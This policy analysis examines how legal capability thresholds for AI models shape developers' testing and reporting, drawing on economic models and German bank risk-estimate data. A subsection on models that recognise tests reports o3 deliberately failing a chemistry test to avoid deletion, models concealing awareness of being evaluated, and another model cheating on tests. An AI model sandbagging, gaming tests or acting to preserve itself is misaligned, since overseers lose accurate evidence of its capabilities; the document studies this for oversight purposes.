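In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. A safer product brings in more revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety improvement it makes.

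In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and both companies have the same costs. Without regulation, they split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer knows that the specialist must make up for any work the developer leaves undone. If the companies still split revenue equally, the developer could contribute nothing and earn 0.245, while the specialist did all the work for almost no profit. The companies take this into account when they bargain, and the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245. The specialist adds the same amount, which brings the product to exactly 0.49, and earns nothing.

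Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share revenue and have costs of this kind, some minimum slightly below the unregulated level will make the product less safe if the rule covers only the specialist. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't have that effect.

Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety rises to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Each company would have liked the other to invest more from the start but couldn't trust a promise to do so. With the investment required by law, each can rely on the other to make it.

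Safety falls by only 2% in the example, and the result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. They may do so for a reliable medical tool, but they have less reason to pay for protection against an attack on strangers. For capability triggers, the main lesson is that it is risky to place a weak duty only on the companies that adapt an AI model, because the original developer may then do less to make it safe.

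This backfiring doesn't occur in a newer model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), in which one AI provider sells to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider bears none of this cost directly, but it can charge more for a safer AI model.

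Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of its work through fees. A minimum safety level for the firms' products has no effect if the firms would exceed it anyway, and a higher minimum never reduces safety investment. A minimum for the provider doesn't reduce total investment either.

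Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modeling competition and bargaining directly, although their model does include bargaining over revenue. The equations suggest a more specific reason, which is that an unregulated specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the developer provides, so total safety falls if the developer does less. Tsoy's firms instead aim for a particular level of safety and make up any shortfall.

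Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the danger. A travel agency can train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but would find it much harder to stop the model from helping hackers if the developer had done little to prevent it. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so the absence of backfiring in the newer model is weak evidence about the AI models that capability thresholds are meant to catch.

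In Tsoy's model, safety work reduces profits, so very strict rules can still lead the firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. A subsidy for safety work could raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers might have to pay for it. Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, so its exit would leave the firms with no model. In a market with several providers, customers could switch to a competitor, and the public would be safer only if the competitor's model met the same standard.

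## Effects on testing and reported scores

A developer can avoid a legal duty by reporting a score that understates what its model can do, without weakening the model or restricting who can use it. This doesn't require falsifying anything. Testers make many choices that affect a score, and a company that benefits from a low score has a reason to put less effort into each of them.

### How a score can understate capability

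To treat a low score as evidence of safety, a developer must make several assumptions about its tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the main ones: the testers have thought of every serious route to harm, any model capable of the real harm could also complete the test tasks, and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions.

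Good elicitation is easier to demonstrate for some dangers than for others. If the worry is criminal misuse, testers can give themselves advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the chance to train it further. If the testers still fail, criminals will probably fail too. This argument doesn't work for a model that might cause harm on its own, because testers need to know the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to show that testers had reached that limit.

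A developer under no legal pressure may still elicit a model's capabilities poorly because skilled testers are scarce and the release date is close. A legal trigger adds another reason to stop testing early, and outsiders would see the same low score in both cases.

The choice of test matters even when every available test is fair. If the hypothetical model that solved 62 of 100 tasks has a true success rate of 62%, it would have about a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold of 60 on a fresh set of 100 equally hard tasks. If the developer has three such sets and can choose which result to report, the chance that at least one result is below 60 rises to about 66%.

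A developer may also prefer to report as little detail as possible. *Test Design*, an economic study of how sellers certify their products, concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. The study isn't about AI, but a developer in a similar position might announce that its model was below the threshold without saying by how much.

AI companies usually want high scores on public benchmarks, so research on distorted benchmarks often concerns inflated scores. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI companies and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. When the benchmark makers kept their questions and scoring weights secret, the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation only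 as a source of hypotheses, and it doesn't cover companies hiding what their models can do. Secrecy prevents a company from training a model on the questions, but it would presumably help less against hidden capability, because the company can still make little effort to get the right answers.

The timing of a test also affects the score. Models gain ability during training, and again when engineers add tools, so an early test will usually give a lower score than a late one. A developer can also postpone a test to delay a legal duty that starts only when a model gets a high score. For example, a company that uses the model internally for three months before testing it avoids the duty for those three months.

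Late or infrequent testing is especially risky when developers rely on early warning signs, meaning abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if enough training separates the warning signs from the dangerous abilities, and that nobody has a method for predicting how much will.

### Why a high score is better evidence than a low one

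*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper, starts from the idea that an AI system's capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited". A system that can break into a well-defended network can also fail to do so, but a system that lacks the ability cannot succeed. Passing a hard test therefore shows that a system is at least that capable, while failing it does not establish an upper limit on the system's capability.

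When developers gain from low scores, a low score can become weaker evidence that a model is safe, while a high score remains strong evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and a test gives a high score to 70% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones. A model with a high score then has a 97% chance of being dangerous, and a model with a low score has a 23% chance. Now suppose that developers begin to gain from low scores and test less thoroughly, so that only 40% of the dangerous models score high. A model with a high score still has a 95% chance of being dangerous, but the chance for a model with a low score rises to 38%.

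High scores can be wrong too. A model may have been trained on the answers, which OpenAI worried might explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, or it may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. But a regulator can check a suspiciously high score by examining how the model reached its answers or by giving it new tasks, whereas showing that a low score is wrong requires getting the model to do better.

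Bergemann and colleagues also examine what a test can achieve when the AI system chooses its own score. In their example, a designer tests a system and then caps how far it may act, for instance with a spending limit. Each system has a capability of up to 1 and a bias, a tendency to go further than people want. The designer wants tighter caps for more biased systems.

If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can give the most freedom to systems with high scores, which weaker, more biased systems can't produce. The designer then does as well as if it already knew each system's capability. If more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help. Under one pattern of bias that Bergemann and colleagues use, the designer would ideally cap a system of capability 1 at 0.70 and a system of capability 0.8 at 0.78. But the stronger system would then get more freedom by scoring as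 low as the weaker one. The designer can do no better than set the same cap for every system.

A legal capability trigger also gives more freedom to models with lower scores. In the paper, the AI system has an incentive to hide its capabilities. Under a legal trigger, the developer would often have that incentive, but similar reasoning applies to anyone who can lower a score without losing anything. How well a trigger works therefore depends on how much a developer would lose by understating its model's score.

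### What it costs to hide capability

The illustrative model of a developer's choice can also include this cost. As before, the developer earns θs − s²/2 from an AI model with capability s, and a law imposes a fixed cost, K, on any AI model that scores at or above a threshold, τ. The developer can now also hide x points of capability from the test at a cost of cx²/2, where c is higher if hiding is harder or riskier. This cost rises faster than x because people are more likely to notice a large understatement than a small one.

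A developer that wants a score just under τ can build a model with capability τ + x and hide x points. Each further point adds θ − τ − x to its earnings and cx to the cost of hiding. The developer stops when these are equal, at x = (θ − τ)/(1 + c). It therefore hides a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the gap between θ and τ and gives up the rest.

Suppose the developer would prefer to build a model with a capability of 75 and the threshold is 60. If c is 4, the developer hides a fifth of the 15-point gap and builds a model with a true capability of 63. If c is 0.25, it hides four-fifths of the gap and builds a model with a true capability of 72. In both cases, it reports a score just under 60.

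The table shows this developer's results, and the last column shows which other developers would also report a score under 60 if the legal duty cost 200.

| Cost of hiding (c) | Points hidden | True capability | Developer's loss from reporting under 60 | Preferred capabilities at which developers report under 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding is impossible | 0 | 60 | 112.5 | 60 to 80 |
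| 4 | 3 | 63 | 90 | 60 to 82 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 56.25 | 60 to 88 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 72 | 22.5 | 60 to 100 |

When hiding is impossible, a developer that prefers a capability of 100 accepts the legal duty, because it would lose 800 by stopping at 60. If hiding is possible and c is 0.25, the same developer builds a model with a capability of 92, reports a score just under 60 and loses only 160. The trigger then misses the most capable models. Reported scores would cluster just under 60 either way, so a regulator who saw only those scores couldn't tell whether developers had held back capability or hidden it.

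A lighter duty gives a developer less reason to report a score under 60. When c is 0.25, the developer that prefers 75 loses 22.5 by reporting under 60, so it would report honestly and accept a duty that cost 22, but would report under 60 to avoid one that cost 50.

Developers can also hide capability after they have built a model. Cutting a finished model's capability from 70 to 60 would cost its developer 700 in revenue. Hiding the same 10 points would cost 200 if c is 4, the same as the legal duty, but only 12.5 if c is 0.25. A developer that can't predict scores well enough to design its model around a threshold may therefore still hide capability during testing to stay under it.

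The value of c should be higher if a developer relies on the score for its own decisions, such as how carefully to guard the model against theft, which customers to trust with it and how closely to monitor its use. An understated score would make those decisions worse, and the more decisions depend on the score, the more the company loses by distorting it. This is the main reason to expect a shared score to be less distorted than one the developer produces only for the regulator.

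But a developer's reliance on its own scores protects the public only where an inaccurate score would hurt the developer. A developer has good reason to want accurate information about whether thieves might target its model, but less reason if the harm would fall on strangers and nobody could trace it to the model. And if it mainly uses the score to decide whether to add safeguards that annoy its customers, it may welcome a low score for that reason as well as to avoid legal requirements.

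A private second test lowers c, because the developer can use the accurate result for its own decisions and report the lower one. If the private test reduced c from 4 to 0.25, the developer that prefers 75 would lose 22.5 instead of 90 by reporting under 60, so it would pay up to 67.5 for the test. It might not need a formal test, since employees who use a model every day learn a lot about what it can do. However, a private result creates a record that an employee could disclose or an investigator could find, and that risk raises c.

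Nobody appears to have measured c for an AI developer. The formula may also overstate the cost of hiding the first few points, because weak elicitation takes less work, which can save the developer money.

### When a developer would rather not know

A developer can also avoid a high score by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, modeled a market where sellers can test quality more easily than buyers can. Sellers in the model test and disclose their results when disclosure is voluntary, because buyers may suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result. Mandatory disclosure lets sellers decline to test without raising that suspicion, because buyers can assume that a silent seller has no result to disclose.

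In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analysed this problem for firms that have to pay to learn about their products. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a product is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The firm earns 100 if customers know the product is harmless, 36 if they know it is harmful and 64 if they consider both equally likely. A test costs 10.

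If the firm must disclose the result, testing brings in (100 + 36)/2 = 68 on average, only 4 more than the firm earns without testing. The test costs more than that, so the firm doesn't run it, and neither the firm nor its customers learn what it would have shown.

If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can announce a good result and withhold a bad one. As long as customers don't think worse of the firm for staying silent, testing brings in (100 + 64)/2 = 82 on average, a gain of 18, so the firm tests. When customers realise that firms are testing, they take silence as a sign of a harmful product, and they end up better informed under voluntary disclosure.

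The result is less extreme in Polinsky and Shavell's full model, where the cost of testing varies between firms. Mandatory disclosure reduces testing but doesn't end it. It also forces firms to reveal the bad results they find, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

A capability trigger could discourage testing more strongly than mandatory disclosure. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm subject to mandatory disclosure still gains from information because it can set a better price. Suppose a developer has a finished AI model and thinks there is a 50% chance that a thorough test would put it over a legal threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers a duty that costs 200, and the law exempts untested models. Testing therefore adds 100 to the developer's expected costs, so the developer will test only if the result is worth more than that. If the chance of a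 high score is 90%, the result must be worth more than 180. The trigger would therefore discourage testing most among the developers with the most reason for concern about their models.

Liability for harm can counteract this incentive. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that firms acquire the socially best amount of information under strict liability. A strictly liable firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so ignorance doesn't reduce what it owes. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless, and the result depends on details of the rule, such as whether a court considers only the firm's precautions or also its decision not to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise these findings in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*.

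Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken the incentive to learn. A firm that investigates may discover that its activity is unusually dangerous and face higher costs, whereas an uninformed firm can insure itself against that possibility. A firm may therefore prefer not to investigate, even if information is free. They note that their analysis of negligence also fits regulatory standards backed by fines, but not penalties that firms can't insure against. Developers probably couldn't insure against a delayed release. Liability also has limited force for the worst harms from AI, because the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

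A law can instead require developers to test, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. The developer can then no longer skip testing, but it still chooses how much effort to put into it. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how firms gather information. In practice, regulators know too little to do so. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a particular flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

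An AI regulator has a harder job because it would have to specify how much skill and persistence testers must apply. A rule requiring twelve attempts at each task would prevent some careless testing, but it wouldn't make testers search for the tools or prompts that best suit a new model.

Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring a developer to list and justify its assumptions, including the assumption of adequate elicitation, and having outside experts review them. If the justification was inadequate, the developer would have to stop development. It would then gain little from a low score that it couldn't defend. But Barnett and Thiergart believed that developers couldn't justify many of the assumptions, so their rule could have halted much of the industry in 2024.

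### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may also underperform without its developer's knowledge. To do so strategically, it has to recognise that it is being tested and connect its score with later consequences.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, o3 worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. Nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it reads that success will be punished, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

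O'Brien also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and the model before it.

| | Previous model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly identified an evaluation | 72% | 80% |
| Disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated | 11% of interactions | 2.3% of interactions |

O'Brien doesn't report how often Opus 4.6 mistook real use for a test. A model that called every conversation a test would identify every evaluation, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show how well Opus 4.6 can tell tests from real use. The fall in disclosure may be more important, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. If models recognise tests without mentioning it, researchers lose some of that evidence.

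Newer models can also recognise tests. Bergemann and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Opus 5 can distinguish evaluations from real use when asked, although it rarely states that it is being tested when the tests are more realistic. Recognising a test is not the same as sandbagging, because a model may recognise a test and still perform as well as it can.

Sandbagging can also develop without strategic reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues explain that if developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the remaining models are those whose misconduct went unnoticed. A capability threshold could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten equally capable versions of a model, and one happens to do badly on dangerous tasks in tests but not in real use. If the developer releases only versions that score below the threshold, it may choose that one, even though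 neither the developer nor the model planned the deception.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, could deceive a government's testers as well as its developer, so a separate test doesn't solve the problem. But using the developer's own score to trigger legal requirements may make the developer less likely to look for sandbagging. A developer that needs to know the model's real ability will want to investigate a surprisingly low score, but it might prefer to accept that score if a high one would lead to a six-month delay.

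Developers also use models to help build the tests. O'Brien notes that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems their developers used to evaluate them. A model aiming for a low score might therefore be able to interfere with the test as well as its own answers. O'Brien raises this as a risk but doesn't claim that either model did it.

### Changes to the thresholds

If a law uses a company's own threshold, the company can avoid a duty by raising that threshold, without changing the model or its score. In the illustration, a developer that prefers a capability of 75 could raise the threshold from 60 to 76 and report its true score. This would be easier than hiding capability, although outsiders can see a change to a published threshold.

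Companies often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them since February 2026. Some revisions add thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its treatment of AI research into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

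Under the version of the policy in force later in 2025, findings about a model's capabilities fairly directly determined the conditions for its release. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that the existing safeguards were appropriate. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold if it had put the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in place and confirmed through a further assessment that the model didn't need more.

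Anthropic's February 2026 revision changed that structure. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, sets rules for how Anthropic chooses outside reviewers of its Risk Reports and what access they get, and puts commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a move away from "hard commitments" and adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other AI developers weren't keeping similar ones.

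Anthropic revised its policy less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the revision. By then the company had more than two years of experience using the policy to draw on. A company might revise a threshold because the old one was badly designed, because competitors had weaker rules or because it wanted to reduce its legal duties, and the new text could be the same in each case.

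When a law relies on a company's own policy, the company's revisions can change the law, whatever the motive for them. A legislature could prevent this by adopting the version in force on a particular date, but a law tied to Anthropic's January 2025 policy would have missed the weapons threshold that the company added two months later.

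## Evidence from banks' internal risk models

Since 2007, many large banks have used their own estimates of borrowers' risk both to make lending decisions and to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. This is a close counterpart to a shared score, and it has produced many years of data. A bank gains from a low risk estimate, much as a developer would gain from a low capability score under a legal trigger. The regulators who designed the system anticipated this problem and addressed it partly by requiring banks to use the same estimates in their own decisions.

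### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put at risk, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Governments set a minimum because deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue encourage banks to take too much risk. The international standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its 1988 agreement sorted assets into a few broad groups and set one capital requirement for each. Banks could then earn more by making the riskier loans within a group, because those loans paid more interest and required no extra capital.

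Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks with approved models use their own risk estimates to calculate their required capital. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within the next year, and a formula converts that probability into a risk weight. The required capital is 8% of the loan multiplied by the risk weight.

Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million without collateral. Under the standard approach, the risk weight for a company without a credit rating is 100%, so the bank needs €800,000 of capital. If the bank uses an approved model and estimates a 0.38% probability of default, the risk weight is about 65% and the bank needs about €519,000. At a probability of 0.54%, it would need about €609,000. The lower estimate reduces the required capital by about €90,000. The outcome of this one loan will almost never show which estimate was right, because the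 company will probably repay in either case.

### The use test

Banks that want to use their own estimates must pass what supervisors call the use test. The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) explains that these estimates must play an essential role in how a bank approves loans, manages risk, allocates capital internally and governs itself. Estimates that a bank produces only for the regulator are "not acceptable".

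The Committee reasoned that a bank using the estimates only to calculate required capital might try to make them low instead of accurate, and that even an honest one would have little reason to keep them up to date. A bank that also uses the estimates to approve loans and set limits has its own reasons to correct mistakes, so the Committee thought supervisors could trust its estimates more.

An earlier draft prescribed the internal uses in detail, but the final rule allowed differences between a bank's regulatory and internal estimates. For example, a bank setting the interest rate on a five-year loan needs to know the risk of default over five years, while the capital formula uses a one-year probability. Capital rules also impose minimum values and require banks to assume bad economic conditions when they estimate losses, which accounting rules may not. The bank must document these differences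 and show its supervisor that they are reasonable. The regulatory estimate doesn't have to be the only or main input to a decision, and a bank can fall short in one area without failing the whole test.

The Committee also listed warning signs for supervisors: a bank uses worse data for its regulatory estimates than for its internal ones, nobody inside the bank would notice the estimates getting worse, or the rating system produces low capital requirements that don't fit the bank's own view of risk.

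It is reasonable to let banks use different risk estimates for different purposes, since pricing a five-year loan with a one-year default probability would be a mistake. But when two estimates differ, supervisors have to decide, using the bank's own explanation, whether the gap reflects two legitimate purposes or a wish to hold less capital.

### Two kinds of loan in the same bank

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied how the new system worked in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted internal models, but those banks made about half of the loans. The data cover loans of at least €1.5 million and include the banks' estimates from 2008 to 2012.

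The banks couldn't switch all their loans at once because supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, typically over about five years. A bank also had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. During the transition, each bank reported estimates for both its approved portfolios and those still waiting for approval, but only the estimates for approved portfolios determined its capital.

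| Average, 2008 to 2012 | Loans whose estimates set capital | Loans still waiting for approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the Basel II formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that looked safer defaulted more often. For loans whose estimates determined capital requirements, the estimates were too low in all five years, including the recovery after the financial crisis. For the other loans, they were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

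These averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same company in the same year, one from a bank whose portfolio had switched and another from a bank whose portfolio had not yet switched. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the company would default within a year. The terms of each loan shouldn't have affected that estimate, because under German loan contracts, a company that defaults on one loan is generally in default on all of them.

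The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined how much capital a bank had to hold, and the gap remained after Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks in each year. If the 0.38% in the earlier example was too low by that much, the right figure was between about 0.49% and 0.54%, and the bank should have held about €66,000 to €90,000 more capital.

The order in which portfolios switched might still have affected the result, but banks generally started with their best models, which should have made the approved models' estimates more accurate. Those models were in fact better at distinguishing the companies that later defaulted from those that didn't, yet they underestimated the overall level of risk. That would be a serious flaw in a test with a legal threshold, where the level of the score determines whether a duty applies.

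### Where the estimates were lowest

If banks were responding to the capital rules, the understatement should be greatest where it saved the most capital. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in a low estimate saves more capital than the same reduction in a high one. Behn and colleagues tested for this pattern using only loans that had already switched. The table divides these loans into four equal groups by their reported estimates.

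| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 0.1% | Almost 10 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| About 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| About 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above about 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

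Sorting loans by their reported estimates exaggerates this pattern, because the lowest group will include many honest estimates that happened to be too low. But if honest errors were the only cause, the estimates in the highest group would have been too high, and they were also too low.

Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Among the banks with the most capital, the understatement disappeared and even reversed. Larger banks, however, understated risk less than smaller ones. Behn and colleagues suggest that the largest banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

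Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The group of loans that looked safest accounts for €24.4 billion of that. Behn and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It measures how far capital fell short of actual risk, whatever the reason, so it shouldn't be read as the amount banks saved by deliberately understating risk.

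### New loans and existing ones

Banks apparently didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers, since the estimates showed no significant change when a continuing loan relationship moved to the new system. The underestimation was concentrated in new lending. Among loans under the new system, estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than estimates for those made in the year before it, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Loans still under the standard approach showed no such difference.

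A sudden fall in the estimates for existing borrowers would have attracted supervisors' attention, but a new loan has no earlier estimate to compare against. Behn and colleagues think that banks may have left unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's management, out of the model. The results could then become less accurate without any change to the model the supervisor had approved.

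The reform also led adopting banks to increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. Within the adopting banks, loans in portfolios that had switched grew by about 8% more than other loans. Smaller banks couldn't afford the new system, so it helped the largest banks gain market share.

### Whether banks knew

The interest rates are the strongest evidence that the understatement was deliberate. Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its low estimate of the risk would have had little reason to charge more.

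This evidence is limited because banks didn't report interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Interest rates can also reflect things other than default risk, such as how much competition a lender faces.

Behn and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- Banks may have persuaded supervisors to approve their most optimistic models first. This would explain low estimates across a portfolio, but not why the problem was worse for new loans.
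- The bank with the most optimistic estimate may have offered the best terms and won the loan. If three banks honestly put a company's risk at 0.7%, 1% and 1.3%, the first is likely to make the loan, and the official data will then contain only its estimate. This probably happened to some extent, but it doesn't explain the higher interest rates.
- The rules may have stopped banks from correcting bad models. However, the mismatch between risk weights and losses was larger under a version of the system that gave banks more discretion. The difference was often too uncertain to be statistically significant.
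- The riskier-looking interest rates may have reflected loans that tend to default together in a recession. But the loans that had switched defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery.

The study can't establish why supervisors let this continue. They may have been too close to the banks, or they may have missed it because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. They also don't judge whether the reform was good overall, since the extra lending may have helped some borrowers.

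They cite three other studies as confirming their findings in different settings: Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Under-reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), and Berg and Koziol's *An Analysis of the Consistency of Banks' Internal Ratings* (2017). This makes it less likely that the result was specific to the German reform.

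### What this says about the use test

All the approved models were subject to the use test, so the German data can't show how accurate the estimates would have been without it. They might have been much worse. To find out, researchers would need to compare banks that relied on their regulatory estimates with similar banks that produced them only for the regulator, a practice the use test forbids.

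But the study comes close to measuring what changes when a legal consequence is added to an estimate that a bank already uses. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank was supposed to be using the estimates internally, but they did not affect its capital for those loans. After approval, they also affected its capital. The gap of 22% to 29% is only a rough measure of this change, because a bank waiting for approval had a special reason to make its model look accurate, so the comparison estimates may have been better than ordinary internal ones.

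Internal use was clearly not enough to keep the estimates accurate. The interest rates suggest one reason: a bank could price in a risk without including it in its official estimate. A loan officer who hears that a company is about to lose its biggest customer can charge more interest and leave the company's rating alone. The bank then makes a sensible decision but still reports a low risk. The use test makes this easier by allowing different figures for pricing, although the bank must justify them. When a bank can keep accurate information in its pricing, leaving that information out of its official estimates does less harm to its own decisions.

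Internal use of a score should therefore help keep it accurate only if the developer's important decisions depend on it. If staff rely instead on private tests or everyday experience with the model, the official score can stay wrong for a long time without causing the company any trouble.

### Limits on internal models

Regulators kept internal models after these problems emerged, but restricted them. The final part of the next agreement, Basel III, came out in 2017. It raised the minimum default probabilities that banks can use, specified in more detail how to make the estimates, and introduced an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the one set by the standard method. That year, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

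Suppose a bank would need €100 million of capital under the standard approach, but its own models produce a figure of €55 million. With an output floor of 70% (a round number for illustration), the bank must hold €70 million. Lowering its estimates further would not reduce this requirement, so the floor removes the reward for extreme understatement without anyone having to prove that it occurred. However, a bank whose models produce a figure of €90 million can still gain by lowering it to €70 million. The floor also requires a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify €55 million to hold an extra €15 million.

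Most of Basel III took effect in the EU on January 1, 2025, with transitional arrangements, according to Mondaq's *Finansregulatorisk*. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) put the average increase in banks' risk charges at 8% once the rules apply fully in 2033.

The output floor may not survive in that form. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) warned that other countries' departures from the international standards had raised concerns about European banks' ability to compete. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector* says the Commission will make proposals on the floor and its transitional arrangements, due in the first quarter of 2027. The Commission intends to keep allowing internal models (European Commission, 2026).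 In October, Wilkes's *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (2026) reported that France's supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting a push for capital relief. Making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033, according to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

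The largest US banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, with a standard formula and with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. This works like an output floor of 100%, because a low internal estimate can't bring the requirement below the standard one. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed replacing the internal-model approach with a single calculation based on standardised rules. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* reports that the agencies estimate the package as a whole would reduce the highest-quality capital required of the largest banks by up to 4.8%.

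The use test is still in place. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), part of its current guidelines, repeats most of the reasoning from 2006. Regulators have added other protections to the test but kept the idea behind it.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Companies default often enough for researchers to check banks' estimates. The German data contain about 238,000 yearly observations of loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own estimates, and roughly 6,000 of them ended in default within a year. But a supervisor who looks at one portfolio can easily miss a problem. In a portfolio of 200 loans, an estimated default probability of 1.8% implies 3.6 defaults a year, and the actual rate of 2.6% implies 5.2. If the 1.8% estimate were correct, the portfolio would still have five or more defaults in about 29% of years, even if each company's default were independent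 of the others. Behn and colleagues could detect the underestimation because they combined data from many banks.

AI regulators can't wait for a similar record of catastrophes. Even if a model's score understates its ability to help with a biological attack, years may pass without one, so the absence of attacks would be weak evidence that the score was right. A single attack would also be hard to interpret, since it might have depended more on the attacker's skill than on the model. A biased capability score could therefore go uncorrected for longer than a biased default estimate.

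Banks also had a common definition of what they were estimating, so two banks that lent to the same company should have reached similar figures. A large difference was suspicious. AI developers' scores can differ simply because their tests differ, as in the earlier example of developers A and B. A regulator could make a similar comparison only if several testers ran the same test on the same model.

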